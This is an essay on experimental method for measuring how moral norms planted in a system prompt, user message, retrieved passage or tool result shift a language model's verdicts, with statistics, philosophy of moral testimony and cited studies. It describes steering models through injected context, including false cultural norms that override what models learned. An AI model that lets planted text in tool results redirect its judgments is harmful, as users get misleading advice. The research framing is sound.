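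Even trivial formatting changes can have measurable effects. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models answering questions about images rose by 6 percentage points when the option letters changed from lower to upper case, and fell by 6 when double brackets replaced single ones. If a search tool returned the norm inside a structured record while the user stated it in a plain sentence, a difference in verdicts could come from the format rather than the source. To avoid this, the tool can return plain prose, or the user's sentence can be formatted as a record, as in the version of the user message that Gema and colleagues formatted as a stored profile.

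Even this design can't separate the effect of the tool role from that of the call before it. Every prompt includes the call, so its presence alone can't explain a gap between channels. But a norm in the tool slot is still a response to a request, unlike one in the system prompt. For the tool channel, the experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the role and of being a response.

A drawback of the frame is that few real prompts contain five remarks about an unfamiliar country, and a model might detect that only one of them is relevant to the question. A smaller experiment with the norm alone and the other slots empty would show whether the channels still rank in the same order.

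### A model for the verdicts

The experimenter can describe all 1,320 prompts with one equation:

log-odds of "wrong" = D + M + x(N + C + I)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | The log-odds of "wrong" for this dilemma when every slot holds a placebo |
| x | 1 for the norm that pushes towards "wrong", −1 for its flipped twin, 0 for the baseline |
| M | The common part: the shift that the norm and its twin share, whichever way they push. It can differ between norms and channels, and is 0 in the baseline |
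| N | The norm's push, averaged over the channels |
| C | How much stronger or weaker the average norm's push is in this channel than across all channels |
| I | The norm-by-channel interaction: how far this norm's push in this channel departs from N + C |

The C terms sum to zero across channels. The I terms sum to zero across channels for each norm and across norms for each channel. Without these constraints, adding any number to every N and subtracting it from every C would leave the equation's fit unchanged.

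Subtracting the flipped twin's log-odds from the norm's and halving the result removes D and M from the equation and leaves N + C + I, the directional part in log-odds. Differences between the C terms are the channel effects for an average norm, and differences between the N terms are content effects. To study the effect of naming a source as well, the experimenter can credit each norm to a commenter in half of the prompts and to an ethics board in the other half, and add terms for the named source to the equation.

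Leaving out x can hide a channel's effect. Suppose an experimenter fits a model in which the channel simply raises or lowers the log-odds of "wrong". A channel that doubles the influence of every norm will raise those log-odds further after the norm and lower them further after its twin. The two changes cancel, so the channel term comes out at about zero.

The equation also shows that a study with one norm can't separate C from I. In the invented counts for Ana, the directional part was 0.79 in the user message and 0.38 in the tool result. The difference of 0.41 contains both terms, so it might reflect how the channel affects norms generally or something peculiar to the sentence about telling the employer. Running the same prompts another thousand times wouldn't separate the two.

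A norm might have an unusual effect only in one channel with one story, and the equation has no term for this. Running each prompt ten times gives some chance of distinguishing such an effect from noise. *DEPART* (2026) describes a similar problem in an analysis of 7 models across about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. The analysis had only one result for each combination of model, benchmark and language, so it omitted a term for the combination because its effect could not have been separated from noise. Repeated runs also avoid the error that *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes in studies that generate one answer per prompt, where variation between runs can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

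### Values and weights

Information integration theory, an old theory of human judgment, predicts an interaction between norm and channel, so such an interaction isn't necessarily a nuisance. The psychologist Norman Anderson developed the theory to explain how people form one judgment from several pieces of information. A person first gives each piece a value on some scale, then combines the values by a simple rule such as adding or averaging. Anderson's *Context Effects as Foundation for Unified Theory* treats valuing and combining as separate operations.

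Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, applied an averaging rule to sources. In the first four of their five experiments, 121 students judged the worth of imaginary used cars, often from a standard guide price and an estimate by somebody who had examined the car. This person might be an ordinary driver or an expert mechanic, and might be a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neither. The basic rule is

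judged price = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

where each s is a value and each w is the weight it receives. The subscripts 0, 1 and 2 stand for the student's initial impression, the guide price and the examiner's estimate.

Expertise mostly affected the weight. With the weight of the guide price set at 1, a neutral examiner with little expertise had a weight of 0.62, and a neutral expert had a weight of 4.33. Suppose the guide says $450 and the examiner says $700. Using the weights and values that Birnbaum and Stegner estimated, the judged price is about $532 if the examiner has little expertise and $641 if the examiner is an expert. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong had tested such models earlier, with used cars and descriptions of people's characters, in *Combining information from sources that vary in credibility* (1976).

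Applied to planted norms, the idea is that the content sets a value and the source sets the weight that this value receives. Kawada and Kellis used "weight" for how much a model's initial view still counts, whereas here it means how much the norm counts. For a flipped pair, the simplest version is

push = channel weight × norm value

where the push is the directional part in log-odds. Suppose that one norm has a value of 2 and another a value of 1, and that the channels have weights of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. These numbers are invented, and so is the order of the channels:

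| Channel | Weight | Push, value 2 | Push, value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| User message | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Retrieved passage | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Tool result | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Strongest minus weakest | | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Strongest divided by weakest | | 2.5 | 2.5 |

An experimenter who tested only the first norm would report a gap of 1.2 between the system prompt and the tool result, while one who tested only the second would report 0.6. Each gap is accurate for the norm tested but not for norms in general, for which the average here is 0.9. The results would look like a failed replication, even though the channels have the same weights in both experiments. The experimenters would have agreed if they had compared ratios, because both norms have 2.5 times as much effect in the system prompt as in the tool result.

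#### The additive alternative

The channel might instead add a fixed amount to every norm's push. The table below keeps the averages for each norm and each channel the same as before, but removes the interaction:

| Channel | Stronger norm | Weaker norm |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1.85 | 1.15 |
| User message | 1.55 | 0.85 |
| Retrieved passage | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| Tool result | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Strongest minus weakest | 0.90 | 0.90 |
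| Strongest divided by weakest | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The gap between channels is now the same for both norms, but the ratio differs. On a graph with the channels on the horizontal axis, the two norms form parallel lines, whereas the weighted pushes form lines that converge as the weight falls.

The two patterns differ for weak norms. If channels multiply a norm's value, a norm with no value has no influence in any channel. If channels add a fixed amount, a norm with an average push of 0.2 would have a push of −0.25 in the tool result, so the model would move against it. An additive pattern can therefore hold for fairly strong norms, but it would be surprising if it also held for very weak ones.

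With only these two norms, the experimenter would need about 260 runs of each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between gaps of 1.2 and 0.6, assuming baselines near 50%. Using forty norms of varied strength makes the check easier. On a graph of each norm's gap against its average push, weighting produces points that rise along a line from zero, while adding produces a flat band.

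Both patterns depend on the scale. In log-odds, the weighted pushes of 2.0 and 0.8 have the same ratio as those of 1.0 and 0.4, which is 2.5. With a baseline of 50%, the first pair becomes 38 and 19 percentage points, a ratio of 2.0, and the second becomes 23 and 10 points, a ratio of 2.3, so the ratio is no longer constant. Anderson had the same difficulty with people's ratings. By his parallelism theorem, if people add two values and their ratings rise in equal steps with their impressions, the graph will have parallel lines. Early experiments often produced lines that weren't parallel, and the cause might have been unequal weights or a rating scale that stretched some impressions more than others. Log-odds are a sensible scale for verdicts, but a norm's influence may not be linear on it, so the experimenter should check whether the pattern holds among stories with similar baselines.

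An interaction can also take a form that neither rule predicts. Norms worded as policies might change verdicts most in the system prompt, while norms worded as reports change them most in the tool result, because each wording suits its channel. No single set of channel weights can reproduce both patterns.

#### When the source changes the value

Birnbaum and Stegner's results show that source and content effects are not fully separate, because a source's bias changed the value that students took from the same estimate. When a neutral person estimated a car at $500, students judging its fair price treated the estimate as about $502. They treated it as $538 when it came from the buyer's friend, who had a reason to talk the price down, and as $459 when it came from the seller's friend. Bias also mattered more when the source was an expert, because the adjusted value was multiplied by a greater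 weight.

A model might similarly correct for a source's bias. If the system prompt says that the deployer is an employers' association, the norm "a worker is expected to tell the employer" serves the deployer's interest, and the model might treat it as an exaggeration of the real custom. The flipped norm goes against that interest. Birnbaum and Stegner found suggestive but inconclusive signs that people gave extra weight to an estimate that went against the source's bias. If models do this, a norm and its twin will have different weights in the same channel. The difference will appear in M, the common part, so changes in M from channel to channel deserve attention.

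The used-car experiments also show how to tell a change of weight from a change of value. Under an averaging rule, giving more weight to one piece of information leaves less for the others. With the estimated weights, raising the guide price from $450 to $650 raises the judged price by $119 if the neutral examiner has little expertise, but by only $37 if the examiner is an expert. If expertise changed only the value of the examiner's estimate, the guide price would have the same effect in both cases.

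For Ana, the second piece of information could be Ben's promise to stay until the firm finds a replacement, which makes her silence less serious. Half of the prompts would include this promise. Suppose the norm shifts the verdict more when it is in the system prompt than when it is in the tool result. If the promise also has less influence when the norm is in the system prompt, the channel has probably changed the norm's weight. If the promise has the same influence in both cases, the channel is more likely to have changed the norm's value.

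This test works only if the model averages. If it adds up evidence in log-odds instead, the promise will have the same influence whatever the norm's weight. Birnbaum and Stegner rejected additive rules for people, and the arithmetic experiments by Kawada and Kellis suggest the same for models. In those experiments, the models' initial view counted for less after a tool result than after a user's report, which averaging would produce if tool results carry more weight. We don't know whether models average on moral questions, but we can check with the baseline prompts. If the promise matters less when any norm is present than when all the slots hold placebos, the model is doing something like averaging.

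### Why four norms are too few

Suppose an experimenter tests four norms and finds that the system prompt influences the model's verdicts more than the tool result does. That finding applies to those four norms as worded. To generalize to other norms, the experimenter has to account for the fact that a different four might have produced a different result.

Psycholinguists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his thought experiment. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests them on many people, and finds the nouns significantly easier. Another picks different words and finds the verbs significantly easier. Each result would hold up if more people were tested on the same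 words, but both would be wrong about nouns and verbs in general.

Ball and colleagues then showed how large such differences can be in a language model. They asked GPT-4 how often "mango" appeared in lists of twenty words, each either "mango" or "peach". It was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when it came after. With "airedale" and "aspidistra" as the two words, and the question first, it was right 29.6% of the time. Each figure comes from 500 trials, with a usual margin of error of about 4 points. That margin covers only what varied between those trials, which was the choice of lists, and not the effect of changing the wording or the words to count. GPT-4 is an old model and current ones may count far better, but the same limit would apply to tests of them.

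Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs made the corresponding argument about messages in persuasion research in 1983. Jackson and Jacobs wanted each study to use several messages per treatment and to count differences between messages as random variation in the treatment's effect, according to Brashers and Jackson's *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"* (1999). Others proposed that studies keep testing one message each and that their results be combined afterwards. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* compares the two approaches and favours many messages in one study as more dependable and efficient. This design has a further advantage for research on planted norms, because separate studies would probably also use different models and prompts.

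#### The arithmetic of sampling norms

Let τ be the standard deviation of a channel contrast across norms, such as the push in the system prompt minus the push in the tool result. With k norms and r runs of each prompt, the standard error of the average contrast is about

√(τ²/k + 4/(kr))

when verdicts are near 50%. The second term is the noise between runs, and more runs shrink it towards zero. The first term contains no r, so it sets a floor of τ/√k. If τ is 0.5, the floor is 0.25 with four norms and 0.08 with forty. The two norms with gaps of 1.2 and 0.6 have a standard deviation of about 0.4, so 0.5 isn't an extravagant assumption.

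| Norm pairs | Runs of each prompt | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 1,600 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 10 | 1,600 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 100 | 16,000 | 0.09 |

Spreading the original 1,600 runs over forty norms instead of four halves the standard error, while doing ten times as many runs with the same four norms hardly improves the estimate. These totals cover two channels and two directions, with one story per norm. Using forty norms leaves few runs per prompt, which makes each norm's log-odds unreliable, so the experimenter should fit the model to the individual verdicts rather than to forty separately calculated shifts.

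A researcher who ignored the variation between norms would greatly overstate the precision of the estimate. With four norms and 1,000 runs of each prompt, the 95% margin of error is ±0.06 if it covers only the noise between runs, but about ±0.8 if the estimate is meant to apply to norms in general. The second margin is more than twice the standard error because the researcher also has to estimate τ from only four numbers.

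This mistake is common in brain-imaging research. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 randomly chosen experiments and judged that 63 clearly called for conclusions beyond the particular pictures, words or sounds they had used. The standard analysis did not allow for this. In simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, a correct analysis reduced the standardised effect by 17% on average with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants made the overstatement worse. Language model runs are much cheaper than brain scans, so it is more tempting to collect a great many runs on a few norms.

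#### Treating norms as random in the analysis

A mixed model is a statistical model that estimates an average effect and how much it varies across a sample of items. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) recommends mixed models for experiments in which a sample of people respond to a sample of stimuli, and shows that ignoring either sample can bias the results considerably. In the crossed design, the norms and stories are samples, but the channels are not, because the experimenter is interested in these four in particular.

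The norms need random slopes as well as random intercepts. The random intercept (N in the equation) lets some norms shift verdicts more than others by the same amount in every channel. The random slope (I) lets the channel contrast differ between norms. A model with only intercepts would fix τ at zero and bring back the false precision. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes code for a similar mixed model and advises adding slopes if the condition varies within items, unless the software can't fit them.

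One objection is that the experimenter writes the norms rather than drawing them at random from all possible norms, and forty customs by one author may share a style or a set of worries. "Norms in general" then means norms that the same writing procedure would produce. It helps to describe that procedure, use several authors, and choose the topics before seeing any results. If norms on the same topic have similar effects, forty norms on eight topics would also carry less information than forty norms on forty topics.

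### Decisions before the first run

Preregistration means publishing a study plan before collecting the data, in a form that nobody can alter afterwards. With forty norms, a few will give odd results, and an experimenter who is free to drop them can create or remove a channel effect. The plan should therefore list the norms, stories and placebos, the model version, the number of runs, the main comparison and the rules for scoring answers. Experimenters can use a pilot study to remove norms that the model treats as absurd, but they shouldn't select norms by how much their effects differ between channels.

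#### Unscorable answers

Models sometimes refuse to choose or answer that it depends. Dropping these replies is harmless only if they are equally common everywhere and would have split in the same way as the rest. Here is an invented case with 100 runs in each channel:

| Channel | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" | Unscorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Tool result | 50 | 20 | 30 |

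The model said "wrong" in 50% of all replies for both the user message and the tool result, but the tool result turned some "not wrong" verdicts into refusals. Dropping the unscorable replies therefore raises the share of "wrong" verdicts to 56% for the user message and 71% for the tool result. The experimenter can report the unscorable rate as a separate outcome and calculate each percentage twice, counting all unscorable replies first as "wrong" and then as "not wrong". Here the range is 50% to 60% for the user message and 50% to 80% for the tool result, so the data don't show which channel would have had more "wrong" verdicts if the model had always chosen.

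Making the model pick A or B avoids most of the problem, but it also produces a verdict when the model would otherwise hesitate. A short test without the forced choice would show how often this happens.

#### Many comparisons

Four channels make six pairs. If the channels don't differ and the experimenter tests each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%. With five models tested separately, it rises to about two in three. If the experimenter names one main comparison in advance, such as the tool result against the average of the two user slots, they can still test it at 5%. For the others, they can use Holm's method, which requires the smallest of six p-values to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on. Once one fails, all the larger ones fail too.

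Thousands of runs can also make very small differences statistically significant. *A validity-guided workflow* notes that models often vary less than people do, which can make effects look large and reach significance easily. The plan can set the smallest difference that would matter, perhaps 0.2 in log-odds, or about 5 percentage points at a baseline of 50%. If the whole confidence interval for a channel contrast then lies between −0.2 and 0.2, that is evidence that the channels are practically equivalent for the average norm, which a nonsignificant result alone can't show.

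#### Changes in the model

A company can update a hosted model without changing its name. In Bronder's experiments, the rate at which Claude repeated a false record halved within four days. If all the conditions are run in random order, an update partway through affects every channel about equally, so it adds noise without favouring one channel. The experimenter should also request a dated version of the model where the developer offers one, record the date of every run, and repeat a small fixed set of prompts each day to detect changes. For an open-weight model, saving the weights and the software that formats the messages prevents most of this problem. That software determines how the roles are marked in the model's input.

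### The objection that source and content are inseparable

All of this assumes that one can change the source while holding the content fixed, which may not be possible. The same words can mean different things from different speakers, and in the used-car experiments the source changed the value of an estimate as well as its weight. Content can also affect how the source is judged. In *Current Research in Social Psychology*, Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin propose that a good argument can persuade people either directly or by making them think its source is an expert. Likewise, a precise and sensible account of Tellmark's customs might make a search result look reliable, while a silly one might make the same search tool look broken.

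The objection doesn't undermine the measurements. An experimenter can move a sentence from the user message to the tool result, or replace it with a different sentence, and measure how each change affects verdicts, however the model arrives at them. Someone deciding where to put a company's guidelines mainly needs to know the effect of moving the text.

Results are often reported by saying how much of a difference came from the source and how much from the content. When the two interact, that split can depend on which one the experimenter changes first. In the weighted example, the norm with a value of 2 has a push of 2.0 in the system prompt, and the norm with a value of 1 has a push of 0.4 in the tool result, a difference of 1.6. If the experimenter changes the norm first, the push falls from 2.0 to 1.0 and then to 0.4, so the source accounts for 0.6 of the difference. If the experimenter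 changes the source first, the push falls from 2.0 to 0.8 and then to 0.4, so the source accounts for 1.2.

Neither order is more correct than the other. With the additive pushes, the total difference is also 1.6, but the channel accounts for 0.9 of it in either order. So a single figure for the channel's share makes sense only if the interaction is negligible. Otherwise, the experimenter can report the channel effect separately for weak and strong norms, or give the channel's share as a range, which is 0.6 to 1.2 out of 1.6 in the example with an interaction.

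## What a changed verdict shows, and when the change is warranted

Suppose adding the norm of telling raises the share of "wrong" verdicts on Ana's silence from 30% to 55%. The model might be obeying the norm by giving the verdict it infers it is supposed to give. It might be reporting that Ana's silence is wrong by Tellmark's standards. Or it might have adopted the norm as a moral view, in which case it would also condemn the same silence elsewhere and act on that view.

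All three can produce the same 25-point shift, but a company that deploys the model has reason to care which one it gets. It may want the model to apply local standards for its customers in Tellmark, but it probably doesn't want a sentence about Tellmark to change the advice given to workers in France.

"Adopting" a norm here refers only to what a model says and does, and leaves open whether the model has beliefs. A planted norm doesn't change the model's weights, so its influence ends with the conversation unless someone saves the text and supplies it again.

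### Telling obedience, reporting and adoption apart

An experimenter can keep the norm in place, change something else in the prompt, and see whether the shift survives:

| Change to the prompt | Obeying | Reporting | Adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The channel with the norm adds that the custom is only background information | Shift shrinks | Shift remains | Shift remains |
| The question asks what the model holds, whatever Tellmark holds | Unclear | Shift disappears | Shift remains |
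| The story moves to a country that the norm doesn't mention | Shift disappears | Shift disappears | Shift remains |

The middle row needs two questions, asked in separate runs: "Do most people in Tellmark think Ana's silence was wrong?" and "Whatever people in Tellmark think, was Ana's silence wrong?" If the norm changes only the first answer, the model is reporting the custom. The result is unclear for an obedient model because the second question asks it to disregard the custom, and it may follow either that request or the norm.

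*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) similarly asks models three separate questions about an observer who could report somebody: "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and "Do you report?" A model could answer each differently without contradicting itself, so a study that asks only one can't show which kind of answer the norm changed.

A model can also change its answer while the old one remains available. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 9,261 everyday situations set in 75 real countries, sometimes adding a false statement about local custom. In one situation, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. Hosts there generally don't open gifts straight away, but the false statement is that they do.

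When the models were told only the country, their written advice matched the documented custom in 58% to 75% of cases. Adding the false norm cut this to between 16% and 43%. A further test on two of the models showed that the norm had overridden their knowledge without erasing it. The researchers prevented everything after the user's message, including the answer, from drawing directly on the norm's words. Among cases the model had answered correctly from the country alone, this raised the share of matching answers from 25.5% to 88.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 17.6% to 85.7% in Gemma 3 12B.

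These questions were about what to do in a given country, so answering them is closer to reporting than to moral judgment. The answers also show that reporting can go wrong, since the models restated the false custom as fact in 58% to 85% of them, even though they had often learned the correct one.

#### Cases the norm doesn't cover

Moving Ana and Ben to Orland, another invented country, changes only whose customs apply. If the norm about Tellmark still makes the model condemn Ana's silence, the model may have adopted that norm. The model might instead assume that Orland has the same custom, so the experimenter should also ask it what most people in Orland think. This test needs the flipped twin too.

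This comparison also helps when the norm changes the facts of the case. If employers in Tellmark rely on hearing about job searches, a model asked for its own view may condemn Ana's silence because she misled her employer. That looks like adoption of the norm, but the shift should disappear when the case is set in Orland, where nobody relies on being told.

The experimenter could also stay in Tellmark and change the act, for example by having Ben plan an early retirement. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats the ability to extend a judgment to similar cases as part of moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and infer the verdict from the reasons or the reasons from the verdict. They can also make both inferences in cases that are similar but not identical.

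But the Tellmark norm contains no reasons, so the model has little to apply to Ben's retirement. Similarly, a person can accept on trust that eating meat is wrong and have no idea what to think about leather shoes. If the shift doesn't extend to retirement, the model may have adopted the norm without understanding it. Moving the story to Orland is therefore the better test of adoption.

### Stated views and actions

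A model that condemns Ana's silence should also be more willing to speak up itself. To test this, the experimenter can make the model an office assistant in Orland that comes across a message about a colleague's job application, and give it one tool for notifying the manager and another for filing the message. If the norm changes the model's verdicts but not its choice of tool, the change in verdicts doesn't reliably predict its actions.

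Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, made this comparison on a larger scale. They asked models for their views on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about whether to fulfil a risky request. They also gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a view, and had another model judge which view the chosen action reflected. They measured the stated views and the actions again after up to ten rounds of debate or persuasion by a second model.

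The table shows how often the stated view or the action changed. Of the five persuasion techniques, appeals to norms are the most similar to a planted norm because they cite what most people think or what others will punish.

| Model | Debate: stated view | Debate: action | Norms: stated view | Norms: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 62.9% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 41.1% | 27.2% |
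| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 22.4% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

Claude's actions changed more often than its statements, while the opposite was true of the other three models. For GPT-5 and Claude, the persuasion technique had a detectable effect on what the models said but not on what they did. Stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, while changes in action kept growing. A single planted sentence might therefore affect verdicts well before it affects actions.

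Geng, Chen and colleagues conclude that changes in behaviour only partly align with changes in stated views. The totals are weak evidence for this. If GPT-5's debate figures cover the same questions, its stated view and its action could have changed together on as many as 40.6% of them or on none, because the two percentages add up to less than 100. For Ana, the experimenter should record both measures for every story and count how often they change together. The main results also lack a comparison with a long conversation on an unrelated subject, so some of the changes may be noise.

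In another part of the study, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing and then answered 51 survey questions. Grok 4's stated view changed in 27.2% of cases and its action in 23.3%. To find out what caused the shifts, the researchers removed the sentences most relevant to each question. In a smaller set of cases with conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted 90% of the time with the full text and 83% to 90% of the time with up to 200 sentences removed. The model may have been responding more to the books' general outlook than to arguments about the question. But 200 sentences are a small part of a long book, so plenty of relevant material could have remained.

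### Whether the change lasts

If a model has adopted a norm, the shift should also last for a few more turns of conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied ten-turn conversations in which the assistant and a simulated user pushed for the same value or for opposing ones. The opposing pairs were self-direction versus security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) versus power. They steered the assistant through its system prompt or by changing its activations, and used a simple classifier on the activations to track which value was stronger.

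Without any steering, all three assistant models favoured self-direction and universalism. When the assistant and the user pushed for opposing values, the value the model already favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, regardless of which of them pushed for it. For a planted norm, this would mean that the model's existing view mattered more than the channel carrying the norm.

That interpretation goes further than the data, because the count, like a final verdict, records which value was ahead and not how far each side had shifted the model. Suppose a model starts 1.0 points in favour of universalism, and the user's pressure towards power cuts this to 0.2. Universalism still "wins", although the user had a large effect.

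The changes over time are more informative. When a system prompt steered Qwen3 14B towards self-direction and the user pushed for security, the score in favour of self-direction fell from 2.10 to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn. When both the system prompt and the user pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards power, the model moved that way for three or four turns, then drifted back and favoured universalism again by the seventh.

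A norm's effect on the first answer may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect on the tenth, and a channel effect could fade too. The classifier was only moderately accurate, and Liscio and colleagues didn't check its scores on the conversations against human judgments. Some of the activation-based steering also reduced the assistant to repeating itself. In Ana's case, an experimenter can avoid both problems by asking for the verdict after one, five and ten turns, in separate conversations with the same filler text.

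### Following the channel's authority

These tests may show how a norm changed the model's verdicts, but they can't show whether the change was warranted. One possible standard is that a norm should influence the model in proportion to the authority of its channel. A company that deploys a model is responsible for what the model tells customers, and the published hierarchies already let deployers shape its answers within limits. If a Tellmark employment agency asks for verdicts by local custom, a model that applied only the customs that fit its default verdicts would be unpredictable and of little use. By this standard, the model's designers should want a norm to shift verdicts more when it appears in the system prompt than when it appears in a tool result.

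But a right to give instructions is no reason to think the instructor correct. The philosopher David Estlund, writing in Cato Unbound (2006), described an "expert/boss fallacy" in the argument that economists should have more votes because they know more about economics. Being right doesn't make someone the boss unless a further principle connects expertise with authority. Inferring correctness from authority has the same gap, so a deployer's place at the top of the conversation doesn't make its view of Ana more likely to be true.

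Sometimes a further fact supplies the missing reason. A deployer that does business in Tellmark probably knows the local customs. That knowledge would be the reason to believe it, and a user who has lived there for forty years has an equally good claim to be believed. If the deployer is Ana's employer, it may be able to give her a new duty by making a rule, but most deployers have no authority over the people in users' stories.

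#### The debate on moral testimony

Philosophers have argued about when people should take someone else's word on a moral question. Hills calls a moral claim given without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals", pure moral testimony. The Tellmark sentence that a worker ought to tell the employer is another example. Many people find it odd to trust such a claim, even when the speaker is reliable and the listener could learn something true.

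Her explanation is that people should aim for moral understanding as well as true beliefs. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. She accepts that people whose own judgment is too biased or too poor should still defer to others.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that moral testimony poses any special problem. In one example, a couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to contribute more to their wedding. The couple stand to gain from a "yes", so the friend is a better judge than they are. Taking the friend's advice means relying on moral testimony, and it seems perfectly sensible. If a man has to phone a friend to find out whether to ruin his suit to save a drowning child, his ignorance is what's disturbing, rather than his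 reliance on testimony.

David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. Deferring to a moral expert can then be obligatory. If a model judged cases like Ana's correctly 70% of the time and an adviser did so 85% of the time, deferring would halve the risk of error, assuming nothing else distinguished the cases.

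All three philosophers base the case for deference on the quality of the speaker's moral judgment, and none of their arguments relies on the speaker's right to issue orders. So a deployer's authority can settle which question the model should answer, such as whether Ana acted wrongly by Tellmark's customs. It can warrant obeying the deployer and reporting the verdict under those customs, but not adopting them as correct.

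Deployers have reputations to protect, which may make their reports of local customs more honest than those on an arbitrary web page. A defender of the authority standard might therefore call deployers more reliable, but reputation is a much weaker reason to trust their moral views, especially on a question that divides thoughtful people.

Sliwa also thinks testimony fails on controversial questions. In a case she takes from Hills, a sensible friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, but another equally sensible friend would have told her the opposite. Testimony fails in the same way when experts disagree about whether a painting is a real Monet. Ana's case is controversial too, so a lone moral claim should probably change a model's own view very little, whichever channel it comes from.

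### Weighing the norm as evidence

Sliwa treats testimony as one piece of evidence among others. If a normally reliable doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, the patient should weigh this against everything else they know about cyanide. A model could weigh a planted norm the same way. A trustworthy approval report would affect the verdict more than gossip would, and neither would make cruelty acceptable. An advantage of this standard is that it applies to every channel and allows a channel effect only where the channel is evidence of reliability.

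It also makes a prediction that an experimenter can check. Before reading either norm, the model doesn't know which custom Tellmark has. If one of the two must hold, its baseline should be the average of its verdicts under each, weighted by how likely it thinks each custom is:

baseline = p × (rate with norm of telling) + (1 − p) × (rate with norm of keeping it private)

where p is the probability of the custom of telling. With the invented counts for Ana, 30 = 55p + 20(1 − p), so p is about 0.29. If the model rates the two customs equally likely in a separate test, the baseline should have been 37.5%, and it isn't treating the norms purely as evidence about Tellmark. With 100 runs per condition, a 7.5-point gap could easily be chance. The calculation also treats the share of "wrong" verdicts as the model's confidence, which is a strong assumption.

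The evidence from false customs is mixed. Arif and colleagues kept the false norm the same but presented it in different ways. The table shows how often the models' advice matched the true custom:

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited to a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Stated without a source | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
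| Credited to hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Followed by the user's doubt | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Weighing evidence requires trusting a guidebook more than hearsay, but the models hardly seemed to check the guidebook against the information they had learned in training. They were also 21 to 33 points more likely to give the true custom when the norm came before the sentence that named the country instead of after it, even though the order of the sentences has no bearing on whether a claim is true.

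The main objection to the evidence standard is that nobody knows how much evidence a moral opinion provides. Going from 30% to 55% multiplies the odds of "wrong" by 2.9. An ideal reasoner would make that change if Tellmark were 2.9 times as likely to have the custom of telling when silence there is wrong as when it isn't. Researchers can estimate such a number for exam questions by checking a source's past answers against the correct ones, but no list of correct answers exists for Ana's case.

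### Respecting the community

A third view is that people deserve to be judged by the standards of the community they live in, at least where those standards harm nobody. The best argument for it is that a model given no local norms isn't neutral. When Arif and colleagues gave no cultural information, the models' advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other countries. A model whose verdicts don't change when it is given a community's norms may therefore be applying another community's customs.

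Training models to resist false norms can also make them less accurate when the stated norm is true. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples that included false norms with corrections. The share of answers that matched the true custom rose to between 85% and 93% when the stated norm was false, but fell by about 5 to 7 percentage points when it was true. They warn that a model trained this way could dismiss someone who accurately describes their own community's custom.

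However, a community can approve of something cruel, and its members often disagree. If most people in Tellmark think Ana should have told the employer, Ben is presumably not among them, and it is hard to see why respecting Tellmark means siding with the majority against him. It is also unclear who can speak for the community, since any channel can carry a false claim about it. The standard supports describing the custom fairly and taking it into account, but gives much less support to adopting it.

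On this view, an accurate description of a real custom should have the same effect whether it comes from a user or a search result, so any remaining channel effect would be an error. Researchers can use invented norms to detect the effect, but such norms are a poor test of respect because Tellmark has no real people whom the model could wrong.

### Do models distinguish helpful from harmful pressure?

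If models weighed moral claims well, they would presumably accept good advice more often than bad. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models and concluded that the models can't tell good advice from bad on moral questions. They used 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 items from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments with an agreed label for each item. Every question had two options, and each was the labelled answer half the time.

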